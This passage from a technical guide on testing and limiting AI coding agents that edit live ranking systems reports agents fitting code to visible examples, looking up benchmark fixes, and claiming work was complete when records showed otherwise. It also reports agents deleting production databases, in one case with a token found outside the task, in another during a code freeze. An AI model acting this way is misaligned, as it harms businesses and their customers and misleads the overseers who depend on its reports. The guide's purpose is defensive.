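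The harness made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 24.4% on average in Claude Code but only 1.4% in Terminus-2. About four-fifths of that gap comes from TIGER, where results varied widely between runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Tian and colleagues then used a language model to sort the agents' 4,425 experiments by type.

| Type of change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
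| Combining several models (an ensemble) | 59.0% |
| Tuning existing settings | 26.2% |
| Changing the training procedure | 6.6% |
| Designing new input features | 4.2% |
| Changing the network architecture | 3.1% |
| Changing the training objective | 1.0% |

The first three types are engineering refinements and make up 91.7% of the total. Ensembles are an easy way to raise a benchmark score, but a live ranker would have to run every model in the ensemble for each request. *AutoRSE* scores only the predictions, so it does not count this extra computation.

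*AutoRSE* divides research ability into four levels: execution, engineering optimisation, algorithmic innovation and conceptual innovation. The agents mastered the first two, showed only marginal ability at the third (the bottom three rows of the table), and remained far from the fourth.

Tian and colleagues rated the novelty of each final solution from 0 to 4, on a scale separate from the four levels, and found that novelty correlated strongly with gain ($r = 0.79$). This suggests that better ideas would help, but it is weak evidence of cause because the tasks differed in how much room they left for both novelty and gains. TIGER, for example, had the most room for gains and also attracted some of the most novel solutions.

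An experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code is more convincing. When the agent had to list eight ideas of its own and pursue the best two or three, it did little better than usual on most tasks and worse on two. When it received a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries, its scores were 13.35% higher on average than with its own ideas. The library included designs suited to the specific tasks, so an ordinary engineer's suggestions might help less. But the agent could implement a good idea once it had one. A team can test an agent's ability to generate ideas separately from its ability to implement them by giving it some tasks with an idea supplied and others with only a goal.

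### Testing tools, workflows and open-ended work

When an agent fails an open-ended task such as "improve this model", it is hard to tell whether the cause was a missing tool, a crashed training job or a poor idea. Gao and colleagues therefore test Meta's ads agent, A-MLE, at three tiers.

The first tier tests basic operations with single-step questions about a model's training settings, metrics and infrastructure. The agent with Meta-specific skills answered 68% correctly, far more than the generic agent or the bare language model. The skills helped most with changes to job configurations, where the agent with them answered every question correctly and the other two scored below 40%.

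The second tier has four multi-step jobs:

- retrain a baseline on the latest data;
- run the same baseline several times and measure how much the results vary;
- compare a baseline with an edited copy;
- evaluate a batch of trained models.

The agent must wait hours for training to finish and tell apart a machine failure and a model that isn't learning. At the third tier, it gets a model, a goal and a computing budget, and must find the best improvement it can.

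Gao and colleagues tested different language models in the same harness, and the weaker ones failed at the second tier. Those models often invented job identifiers or did not wait for jobs to finish. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and later Sonnet models, Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 completed more than 90% of the work on average.

At the third tier, the ranking depended on the prompt. With a basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 explored most boldly and the Sonnet models were cautious. With a stressful, competitive prompt, Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement, while GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of its earlier gains. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model now. But a new prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can, so a team should test a new prompt as carefully as a new model.

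### Why public coding scores transfer badly

Vendors often advertise coding agents with scores from public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that in one such benchmark, SWE-bench, the agent receives a code repository and a description of a real GitHub issue, and must write a patch that resolves it. Automated tests check whether the patch works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that people reviewed for quality.

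OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions during training. A model can therefore pass by remembering a solution. According to Useful Machines, a blog that summarises the findings, OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which can cause correct solutions to be rejected. Those tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, and tasks outside the audit may also be flawed.

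OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, then retracted that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the flaws to drawing tasks from real software projects, which made some tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set that classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Some tests accepted only the exact class names the original programmers had chosen, so an agent could pass only by guessing or remembering them.

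Even a flawless benchmark of this kind would cover only part of the work on a live decision system. A test can check a bug fix against a known correct result, but a new reward definition has no such result to check against, as the sharing edit showed. An agent's record on bug fixes gives little reason to trust its judgement on reward definitions.

### Whether the same work gets the same verdict

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) checked how stable the verdicts of such tests are. The researchers used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies its own coding agent and compares the versions by their SWE-bench scores. They reran the tests on 1,929 archived evaluations, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

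Only two of the 1,929 cases gave mixed verdicts on the faster machines, and the same agent version still came first. Changes in the test environment mattered more. In 23 cases, all six reruns gave a different verdict from the archived one. Seven of these followed a revision of the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that needed a web page, which the sealed reruns could not reach. The last seven had no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the software images that the tests run in changed another 16 verdicts.

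These numbers are small. A few changed verdicts could not alter the result here, because the best version had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, but they could easily change which agent a team chooses when the two are one task apart.

Ding and colleagues reran the tests on finished patches, so their results measure variation in the tests rather than in the agents, which vary far more. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents and scored the resulting agents from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol did one of these tasks three times under the same conditions, and its scores were 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Measuring this variation requires having the agent repeat the whole task, because repeating the tests on one saved patch would miss it.

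A test can also give the same wrong result every time. Ding and colleagues chose 11 tasks where this seemed likely and ran the tests offline, with only the software packages that the reference solution needs. The reference solution passed all 11 tasks. But of 15 other patches that had passed before, six failed because they needed different package versions, and all six passed once those versions were available. The share would be lower for ordinary tasks. In a broader sample, a different offline setting rejected none of the 59 patches it could have affected. Still, checking a new test only against the reference solution would miss this fault.

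### How agents raise a score without doing the task

An agent can sometimes pass a test by looking up the answer. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports a June 2026 finding by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks and concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix from the repository's history or the web in 63% of them. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

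The retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. The agent could evidently pass many of those tasks without looking up the fix, though some of these passes may have come from memory. The original score therefore overstates what the agent can do, but counting every retrieved fix as a failure would understate it. Blocking access to the fixes during the test avoids having to decide how to score them.

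An agent can also fit its work to the examples it can see. In the *AgentSWE* creation tasks, the agent receives a written requirement and two example cases, and can submit versions to be scored on those examples. The graders then run the final product on six hidden cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

One task was to build an agent that answers questions about databases. Qwen3.6, a small open model, wrote a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. Over ten rounds, its score on those examples rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. It then failed all six hidden cases. In five of them, it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it did not recognise the request. The feedback on the last round had included the criticism that the dashboard switched between fixed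 panels instead of using the data.

Stronger models did similar things. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the same task scored 99 on the examples but 11.0 and 6.5 on the hidden cases. Across all creation tasks, the 11 products that scored at least 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The hidden cases are demanding, and a language model does most of the scoring, so the exact averages matter less than the size of the gap.

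The problem also arose when DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to improve an existing office assistant. It added instructions for the types of task it could see and used keywords to choose between them. The assistant gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks but lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. A team that measured only the visible tasks would have missed the loss and replaced the working assistant with a worse version.

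Some agents also claim success they have not achieved. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared the agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. In nine of 61 reports, the records contradicted a claim that the work was complete. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol said its final program produced the required reports for both examples, but it had never run that version. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure turned out to be false. Claims of success therefore need checking, although an agent's admission of failure is useful evidence.

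Reading the code is a poor substitute for running it. A language model marked the products' source code without running them. Excluding Qwen3.6, which did badly on both measures, the average mark was 44.2 for products that later scored zero and 45.8 for the rest.

### A test procedure

A team can prepare its own test in five steps.

1. Collect tasks from the team's own repository. Past changes to training configuration, data pipelines and reward definitions make good tasks, in roughly the mix that the agent will face. Private and recent changes are less likely to be in the model's training data. The agent should get the code as it stood before each change, without the later history and without open web access. Some tasks should have no good solution, such as an idea that engineers already know has no effect, to test whether the agent admits it.

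2. Write checks that the agent can neither see nor edit. The checks should reject the unchanged code, and accept both the engineer's solution and a different correct one. They should also look for silent failures, for example by confirming that a new scoring rule actually alters the order of the videos. The agent can still have a couple of visible examples. On two *AgentSWE* tasks, giving the agent two examples raised its hidden score by about 30 points compared with none, and giving it four brought no further gain.

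3. Run the whole agent several times on each task, each time from a clean copy, and set the required pass@k or pass^k in advance. Small tests can't establish high reliability. If an agent succeeds in 20 independent trials out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a failure rate above 3% takes 99 trials without a failure. Repeating one task 99 times does not count, because it gives no information about other tasks.

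4. Read the records of some successful runs as well as the failed ones, looking for copied answers and code written for particular examples. Failures that the agent reported should be counted separately from those it presented as successes. An engineer can deal with the first kind straight away, whereas the second kind may pass unnoticed to the next stage.

5. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or any other part of the harness changes. The old and new versions should run side by side on the same machines, since a change in the test environment can also alter the results. Some tasks should stay in reserve. Once engineers have used a task's results to improve the harness, they have started fitting the agent to that task themselves, and they need a fresh one to find out whether the improvement is real.

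## Limiting what the agent can reach

A coding agent will meet situations that the designers of its tests didn't think of, and the harm it can do then depends on which systems and data it can reach. Since 2025, several coding agents have deleted live databases. None of these databases was part of a recommender, a clinical model or a tutoring system, but agents that edit those systems work with the same kinds of credentials, databases and cloud services.

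### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The two accounts agree on the main steps.

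1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had did not work there.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
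4. The token gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent used it to send one delete command, and Railway's server carried out the command immediately, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume belonged to the live system. Its backups disappeared from view along with it, and the newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

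When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command, because a model produces such an explanation afterwards and it may not match the actual cause.

Press reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the company could not fully recover the most recent months of data, and Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes that loss as permanent. Both match Crane's post, which he wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also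 reports that the data was restored "apparently in full".

According to Abdelwahab, the delete command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovery used, but either way, PocketOS could not have restored its recent data without Railway's staff.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, down to a single environment of a single project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent. But PocketOS needed this token to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service. The ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict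 where the holder can act but not which operations the holder can perform there, so Crane is right that they could not be limited by operation.

### Three incidents with other causes

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted live data belonging to SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the code). SaaStr says the biggest cause was that development and live use shared a single database, which its staff had not realised. The agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty. It had also kept changing the code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then wrongly told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. After the incident, Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically.

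The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers let Amazon's own agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it.

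On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistakenly gave the database tool Prisma the address of a live database instead of a disposable one. A developer had let the agent repair the database structure of a personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Prisma changes a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that older versions of Prisma replay these migrations in a disposable copy called a shadow database, which they empty at the start of every run without asking.

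Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that the reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries on software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated migration files did not include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Backups and other sources saved most of the content.

The table separates the agent's part in each case from the infrastructure's.

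| Incident | What the agent did | What the infrastructure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Ran destructive commands during a code freeze | Development work took place on the live database |
| AWS, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated an environment, in the Financial Times' account | The engineer had broader permissions than intended, and no second person had to approve |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Used a token it had found to delete a volume nobody had asked it to delete | A token made for web domains could delete live data at once |
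| Personal website, July 2026 | Entered the live database's address as the disposable one | The agent had full access to live data, and the tool erased it without asking |

### Who was at fault

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual change. Madden similarly calls such losses "tool failures" rather than agent failures, although his company makes Prisma and he is promoting a version without the shadow database. Crane blames both Cursor, for safeguards that failed, and Railway, for an interface that let one command erase everything.

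Others emphasize the agent's role more. Abdelwahab points out that nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a database and that it acted on its own reading of the task. An AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages at AWS were "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent work without intervention. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document about later incidents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

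Amazon is right that permissions determined how far the damage could spread, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But a permission that is safe for a deployment script can be unsafe for an agent. A script runs only the commands someone wrote into it, whereas the PocketOS agent searched for a token and used it for a purpose nobody had given it.

Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. These incidents can't show whether they are, because nobody has counted the sessions in which agents did no damage. Whoever was to blame, permissions are the better place to start, because an operator can change them without having to repair the model's judgement, which an operator can't do.

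### Why a prompt does not enforce a rule

An instruction in a prompt is part of the model's input and makes some outputs less likely. The harness runs whatever command the model produces, unless a program in the harness or on the server refuses it. At PocketOS, Railway's server received a valid token and a delete command. Cursor's safety rules were not part of that request, so they could not affect how the server responded. Crane reaches the same conclusion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

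Written rules also have gaps. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Most engineers would extend that rule to deleting a database, but the rule didn't cover it, because git tracks the history of code and doesn't manage Railway's volumes.

Disney's agent system offers a harmless example of the same weakness. *AURA* describes a prompt that contains a list of 13 failure categories and an instruction not to invent new ones. In one run the model produced 16. The system's designers learned to add a program wherever they needed certainty. In an early run, the model invented 904 session identifiers, which looked plausible because they contained the names of real collections. A program now removes any identifier that is not in the input.

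Even rare violations become likely over many tasks, by the same arithmetic as pass@k. If an agent breaks a rule with probability $q = 0.001$ on each task, and the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 tasks is about 63%. Clear instructions are still worth writing because they take little effort and probably lower $q$, but they are enough on their own only where a violation does little harm.

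A better model may also lower $q$, but Crane was using what he considered the best model on the market. The developer in the July case complained that weaker models had never wiped his database. Even if $q$ fell tenfold, to 0.0001, there would still be about a 10% chance over the same 1,000 tasks.

Warnings from tools have the same weakness as prompts when the agent can override them. Madden describes database tools whose error messages name the option that turns off the protection, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish its task can add the option and run the command again. In one case he cites, a request about a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at the live database and no check caught it.

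### Credentials and separate environments

Each task should have its own credential, which covers only the systems and actions the task needs and expires when the task ends. If the PocketOS agent had held a credential for staging only, its delete command would have failed regardless of what it assumed about the volume.

The agent must also be unable to find other credentials. If it runs under an engineer's account on the engineer's laptop, it can read any token stored there. Running it on a separate machine or in a container with no stored secrets prevents this. Railway now offers a connection for agents in which the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to open. The resulting tokens are short-lived and are never stored on disk. An agent could still bypass the tools this connection provides if a broad token were left in a file, just as the PocketOS agent bypassed the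 tools meant for it. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

Narrow credentials take time to set up for every new kind of task. They also make the agent stop more often, since it will sometimes lack a permission it needs. If that happens in the evening, a training job may wait until someone arrives the next morning. Ready-made sets of permissions for common tasks can shorten these delays.

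A separate environment needs its own database and credentials. SaaStr used one database for both development and production, and PocketOS had a staging environment but left a key to the live one where the agent could reach it. It is safest if the agent's environment contains no address or password for the live system.

A tool that has to work with both staging and live databases can check which one it is connected to. In Prisma 8, each database carries a marker that records the version of its structure, and a migration will not run if the marker differs from the expected version. This should stop many mix-ups, but if the staging and live databases have the same structure, their markers may match too. *AURA* describes a system in which every component requires the name of the streaming platform it is working on. This seemingly redundant requirement caught bugs that would have mixed the two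 platforms' data. A team could likewise require the environment's name, with no default value.

The drawback is that engineers have to keep a second system's structure and data up to date. Some faults will still appear only with live data.

### Letting the agent work on copies

An agent can do much of the work on a decision system without writing to the live service, including diagnosing a recommender's mistakes, training a new model and scoring it on past data. AURA's agents, for example, have read-only access to viewing records and make their edits in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the code). An engineer must approve each change and can check the original session records behind it.

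Replit says its agent now reads live data through a read-only replica, a copy that follows the production database but does not accept changes. A delete command sent to the replica fails however the agent words it.

Both methods leave some risks. An agent with read access can still copy a user's viewing history into a log or send it to an outside service, so the copy should leave out personal details that the task doesn't need. The sandbox also needs a check for secrets, because any token saved in the repository is copied with it.

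Limiting access barely slows the agent while it is reading. Replit warns only that very recent changes can take a moment to appear in the replica. The delay is larger when the work has to leave the sandbox. At Disney, people still start candidate-model training and A/B tests by hand, whereas YouTube's agents start both themselves. Disney's process is slower, but an agent's mistake cannot reach a viewer without an engineer's approval.

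### Changing a live system within limits

An agent that starts A/B tests can't work only on copies, because a test changes what some live users get. Kuaishou's agents start such tests. In *AgentX*, the agent that proposes ideas must keep each one within an "allowed change surface", the part of the system it may change. Even so, about 20 of the 268 ideas rejected in review had broken a hard rule or gone outside the permitted scope, so a check outside the agent is necessary.

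A parameter whitelist is a strict version of this idea. It lists every setting the agent may change, with a permitted range for each, and a program rejects any other change. For the video ranker, the list might allow learning rates between 0.01 and 0.2 and a small range of weights for shared videos, but leave out the number of users in a test. The agent must not be able to edit the list or the program that enforces it.

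A list of forbidden commands is a weaker control than limiting access because someone has to foresee every dangerous command. The command that erased the database in July 2026 was `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison.

A whitelist doesn't ensure that a permitted value is a good one, and it removes some of the reason for using an agent. If the list contains only numbers, the agent is doing hyperparameter tuning, which classical tuners did better in the comparison described earlier. A team that wants the agent to rewrite a reward definition has to allow code changes, which can't be checked against a numerical range, so someone must review each one.

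Actions that destroy data or affect many users should require approval from outside the agent. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can configure which actions it may take. After the December interruption, AWS began requiring peer review for production access.

A more secure design also keeps the credential needed to make changes away from the agent. The agent submits a request, and a separate service works out what the change would do. If a person approves, the service makes exactly that change with its own credential. Madden has announced such a service for Prisma's hosted databases. It would first test a migration on a copy of the live database, then back up the live database just before running the migration there. The service had not been released when he wrote, so it has no track record yet.

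The person approving a command needs to see its effects as well as the command itself, since few people would have refused a command called `diff`. Prisma 8 labels each database operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, and it lists the data that a change would destroy. The list makes a request easier to judge, but it does not replace approval, because an agent can itself type the option that accepts the data loss.

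Approval is probably the slowest of these controls. Reviewing 100 changes a week at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. If only three of those changes are destructive and the rest go through automatic checks, reviewing takes half an hour. A reviewer with three requests is also more likely to read them properly than one with a hundred. The agent still has to wait until the reviewer is free, so teams should group destructive changes where they can.

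### Backups the agent cannot delete

Like PocketOS, the website DataTalks.Club lost access to its backups along with its data. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Code ran a "destroy" command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The command deleted the site's database, which held two and a half years of records, and the snapshots that the site's operator, Grigorev, had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day.

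In both cases, the command that removed the live data also removed or hid the backups. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent never has the credential needed to delete it. The simplest way to arrange this is to keep backups in a separate account, preferably with a different provider. Someone should also restore a backup from time to time to check that it works, as Grigorev now plans to do.

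A delay before deletion gives further protection. Railway already waited 48 hours before deleting volumes through its dashboard, so users could cancel, but it deleted volumes immediately when the request came through its API. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the same delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

These measures hardly slow the agent down. They mainly require storage and staff time, and a team that does want to free the space has to wait two days. They are a sensible first step for a team that doesn't yet have the resources for the other measures.

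But a backup helps only if someone notices the damage while a good copy still exists. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, because an empty database is easy to notice. If an agent overwrote part of a recommender's training log, the ranker might keep working with no visible fault, only slightly worse than before, and each new backup would contain the damaged log. A team should therefore keep some old copies for longer than such damage is likely to go unnoticed, which for training data could be months.

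## Checking agent-written code before it runs

An agent with narrow permissions can still make a faulty change to the code it may edit. The fault does the least harm if it is found before training or release, when it has not yet wasted training time or reached users. Compilers and ordinary tests find many faults at this stage but often miss silent failures, in which the system raises no error but gives wrong or useless outputs.

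### Three faults that compile

*AgentX* describes three silent failures that can occur when Kuaishou's agent edits the recommender: an invented feature name, a scoring rule that never runs, and a change that is on by default.

A reviewer could easily miss a made-up field with a name like "author live CPM boost" because it resembles a video's real attributes. Kuaishou addresses this with lookups in a schema, which lists the fields that exist. The agent has separate lookup tools for fields that describe users, videos and the context of a request, and it must query the right tool before its code reads a field. A team can enforce this rule with a program that extracts every field name from the finished patch and rejects any that are not in the schema.

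The lookup checks only that a field exists, so it can't catch an agent using the wrong one. If the schema has watch time in both seconds and milliseconds, the agent can pick the wrong field and still pass the check. The app-store table that went six months without an update would also have passed, because its fields existed.

Before coding, Kuaishou's agent writes a plan that lists the files that may change. A file-coverage check then looks for necessary edits missing from the patch, such as the one that registers a scoring rule. The serving system loads only the rules on a central list, so an unregistered rule never runs.

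The third fault affects users as soon as the code goes live. If a patch multiplies every video's score by a new factor, release alone changes what people see, before anyone has set up a test. Kuaishou therefore requires a feature switch that starts off:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the switch is off} \\ S \cdot m & \text{if the switch is on} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the existing score and $m$ the new factor. Any code that applies $m$ without checking the switch breaks the rule.

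Another test covers both the missing registration and the unguarded change. It replays a few thousand saved requests through the old code, the new code with the switch off, and the new code with the switch on. The scores should match the old ones exactly when the switch is off. At least some should differ when it is on, and if none do, the rule probably isn't connected. The sample has to include requests that the rule should affect. The test must also keep the ranker's random choices the same in every run, or harmless differences will look like faults.

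### A quality score and its blind spot

Kuaishou also grades each coding task with a weighted sum of eight factors, $Q = \sum_i \lambda_i s_i$, where each $s_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and 1 is perfect.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Invented attributes | 0.22 |
| Extra rounds of repair to match the plan | 0.18 |
| Human intervention | 0.18 |
| Breaches of repository patterns, such as incomplete registration | 0.12 |
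| Number of dry runs | 0.10 |
| Corrections to calls in the in-house ranking language | 0.08 |
| Breaches of the project's C++ conventions | 0.06 |
| Corrections to C++ syntax | 0.06 |

The human-intervention factor is 1 if nobody had to step in and 0 otherwise. A dry run compiles the branch and checks that it works with the rest of the system. The dry-run factor is $\max(0,\ 1-(N-1)/2)$ for $N$ dry runs, so a single run, the ideal, scores 1, two score 0.5, and three or more score 0.

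Suppose an engineer has to help once, the patch needs two dry runs, and everything else is perfect. The score is

$$1 - 0.18 - 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

A second patch scores zero on invented attributes and full marks on everything else. Its total is $1 - 0.22 = 0.78$, so it ranks above a patch whose only problems were that it needed some help and an extra dry run. Raising the pass mark to 0.80 would reject both.

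The score makes sense for its main purpose, which is to track how well the agent works without help. It also counts faults that the agent has already corrected, so a zero for invented attributes doesn't prove that any remain. But a score that lets strengths offset a fatal fault can't decide whether a patch is safe to run. That decision needs hard gates, which are conditions that a patch must meet whatever else it does well:

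$$\text{accept} = g_{\text{fields}} \times g_{\text{registration}} \times g_{\text{switch}} \times g_{\text{tests}}.$$

Each $g$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so one failure is enough to reject the patch. The weighted score can still help compare two versions of the agent.

Kuaishou does use a hard gate when it improves the agent's instructions. The agent redoes old changes without seeing the engineers' code, and a language model scores the results out of 5. To pass, a patch needs a weighted average of at least 4 and a score of at least 4 for the correctness of its logic. Keeping new behaviour behind a switch that is off by default counts for only 10% of the average and has no minimum score, so a patch that scored zero on this and full marks on everything else would average 4.5 and pass.

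A gate also has to apply to the exact code that will run. Jarmak recommends that when a candidate fails, the corrected code should count as a new candidate with its own identity and verdict. Otherwise an agent could pass the checks, make one last seemingly harmless edit and release unchecked code.

### Who is responsible for a coding failure

*AgentX* attributes over 95% of the agent's coding failures to infrastructure and fewer than 5% to algorithmic mistakes, but its own breakdown only weakly supports that claim.

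| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wiring error in the ranking language or in the setting that forces a change on for debugging | 35% |
| Breach of a compiler rule | 20% |
| Badly structured branches when several ideas share the code | 15% |
| Misjudged state of the dry run | 10% |
| Local test environment unavailable | 10% |
| Breach of the dry run's launch rules, or leftover edits in the working copy | 5% |
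| Log-reading error that looked like a bug in the code | 5% |

The rows add up to 100%, and none covers algorithmic mistakes. The first three account for 70% of the failures, and all three concern code the agent wrote. An engineer who wired a rule wrongly or misplaced an `else` would normally take responsibility for it. Kuaishou's quality score likewise counts such errors against the agent, deducting marks for C++ corrections and misuse of the ranking language.

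On a stricter count, only the unavailable test environment and the log-reading errors, which total 15%, are clearly outside the agent's control. The dry-run problems, another 15%, could be within its control or outside it.

The report's advice to give the agent templates for the framework's conventions holds under both counts, because templates should prevent many wiring and compiler errors however they are classified. The classification matters more to a team that wants to use a similar agent on its own code. Better infrastructure would avoid the failures if infrastructure really caused them, but if the agent struggles with unfamiliar conventions, it will probably struggle with the new team's conventions too.

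The breakdown also covers only failures that someone or something noticed, so it leaves out the silent ones.

### Invented functions and files

Meta's ads agent makes similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues list five recurring failures, with a remedy for most of them.

| Failure | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| The agent calls a plausible function that does not exist | Checks before training catch the call, but use some computing time |
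| Someone updates the baseline, and the agent's gain disappears | Comparison with the current baseline, which reduces the problem |
| A machine fault looks like failed training, and the agent drops a good idea | A retry loop that tries to distinguish the two |
| The agent promotes a change after one lucky run | Automatic reruns when results vary too much |
| A weaker model invents job identifiers or pretends to have finished | None reported |

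Only the invented function is visible in the code. The other four appear once training starts, so later stages would have to handle them even if the code check were perfect.

In Disney's agent, the model that proposes code changes gets a list of file paths and line counts because the full source wouldn't fit in its context window. It has to refer to files it hasn't read, so it may invent some. *AURA* describes two checks on its suggestions. Another model assesses each one for correctness, feasibility and side effects, and sends failures back for revision. A program then compares the suggestions that pass with the repository to find nonexistent files, missing imports and other false references.

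The team checked the code suggestions against four criteria: whether every file exists, whether the change targets the diagnosed cause, whether an engineer could implement it as described, and whether it avoids destructive changes. On both streaming platforms, the suggestions met one criterion before a round of improvements and three after it. This is modest evidence because language models did the judging. Passing these checks shows that a change fits the code but not that it will help. The two genre fixes that failed to improve the rankings had presumably passed them.

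Language models make up some facts only because their prompts omit them, and supplying those facts solves the problem. Disney's agent used to exaggerate how serious a problem was because its prompt left out the number of affected sessions, so the model had to infer it. Adding the counts fixed this on both platforms. Kuaishou follows a broader rule when its agent tests new model designs. The language model may make judgements, but ordinary code must supply every objective fact, such as the AUC, which a program reads from the training logs so that the model cannot misreport it.

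### Small edits instead of whole files

Wang and colleagues found that YouTube's agent made valid proposals much more often when it wrote only the lines that change, although they give no figure. Short edits also take up less of the prompt, which leaves room for about 100 past experiments.

Small edits are also easier to review. When the agent submits a whole file, a comparison tool can show what changed, but some changes may be accidental, and the reviewer has to work out which ones the agent intended. With a ten-line edit, the reviewer can assume that every changed line is deliberate.

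Even a small edit can have a large effect, and it may no longer fit if the file has changed since the agent read it. Two edits that are each correct can also conflict when combined. Kuaishou's branching errors, for instance, arose between ideas that ran in parallel. It is therefore safest to apply the edit to the current version of the file and test the complete result.

### Tests suited to machine-learning code

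A test can check whether the code computes what the team asked for, even though it can't supply the correct ranking for a user. For the sharing edit, which adds a bonus to the reward, a test can use two log records that are identical except for the share. If the bonus is 0.1, the reward for the shared video should be exactly 0.1 higher, and the reward for the other video should not change. This test would catch code that adds the bonus twice or adds it when the share field is empty.

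Four other kinds of test look for faults that are common in machine-learning systems.

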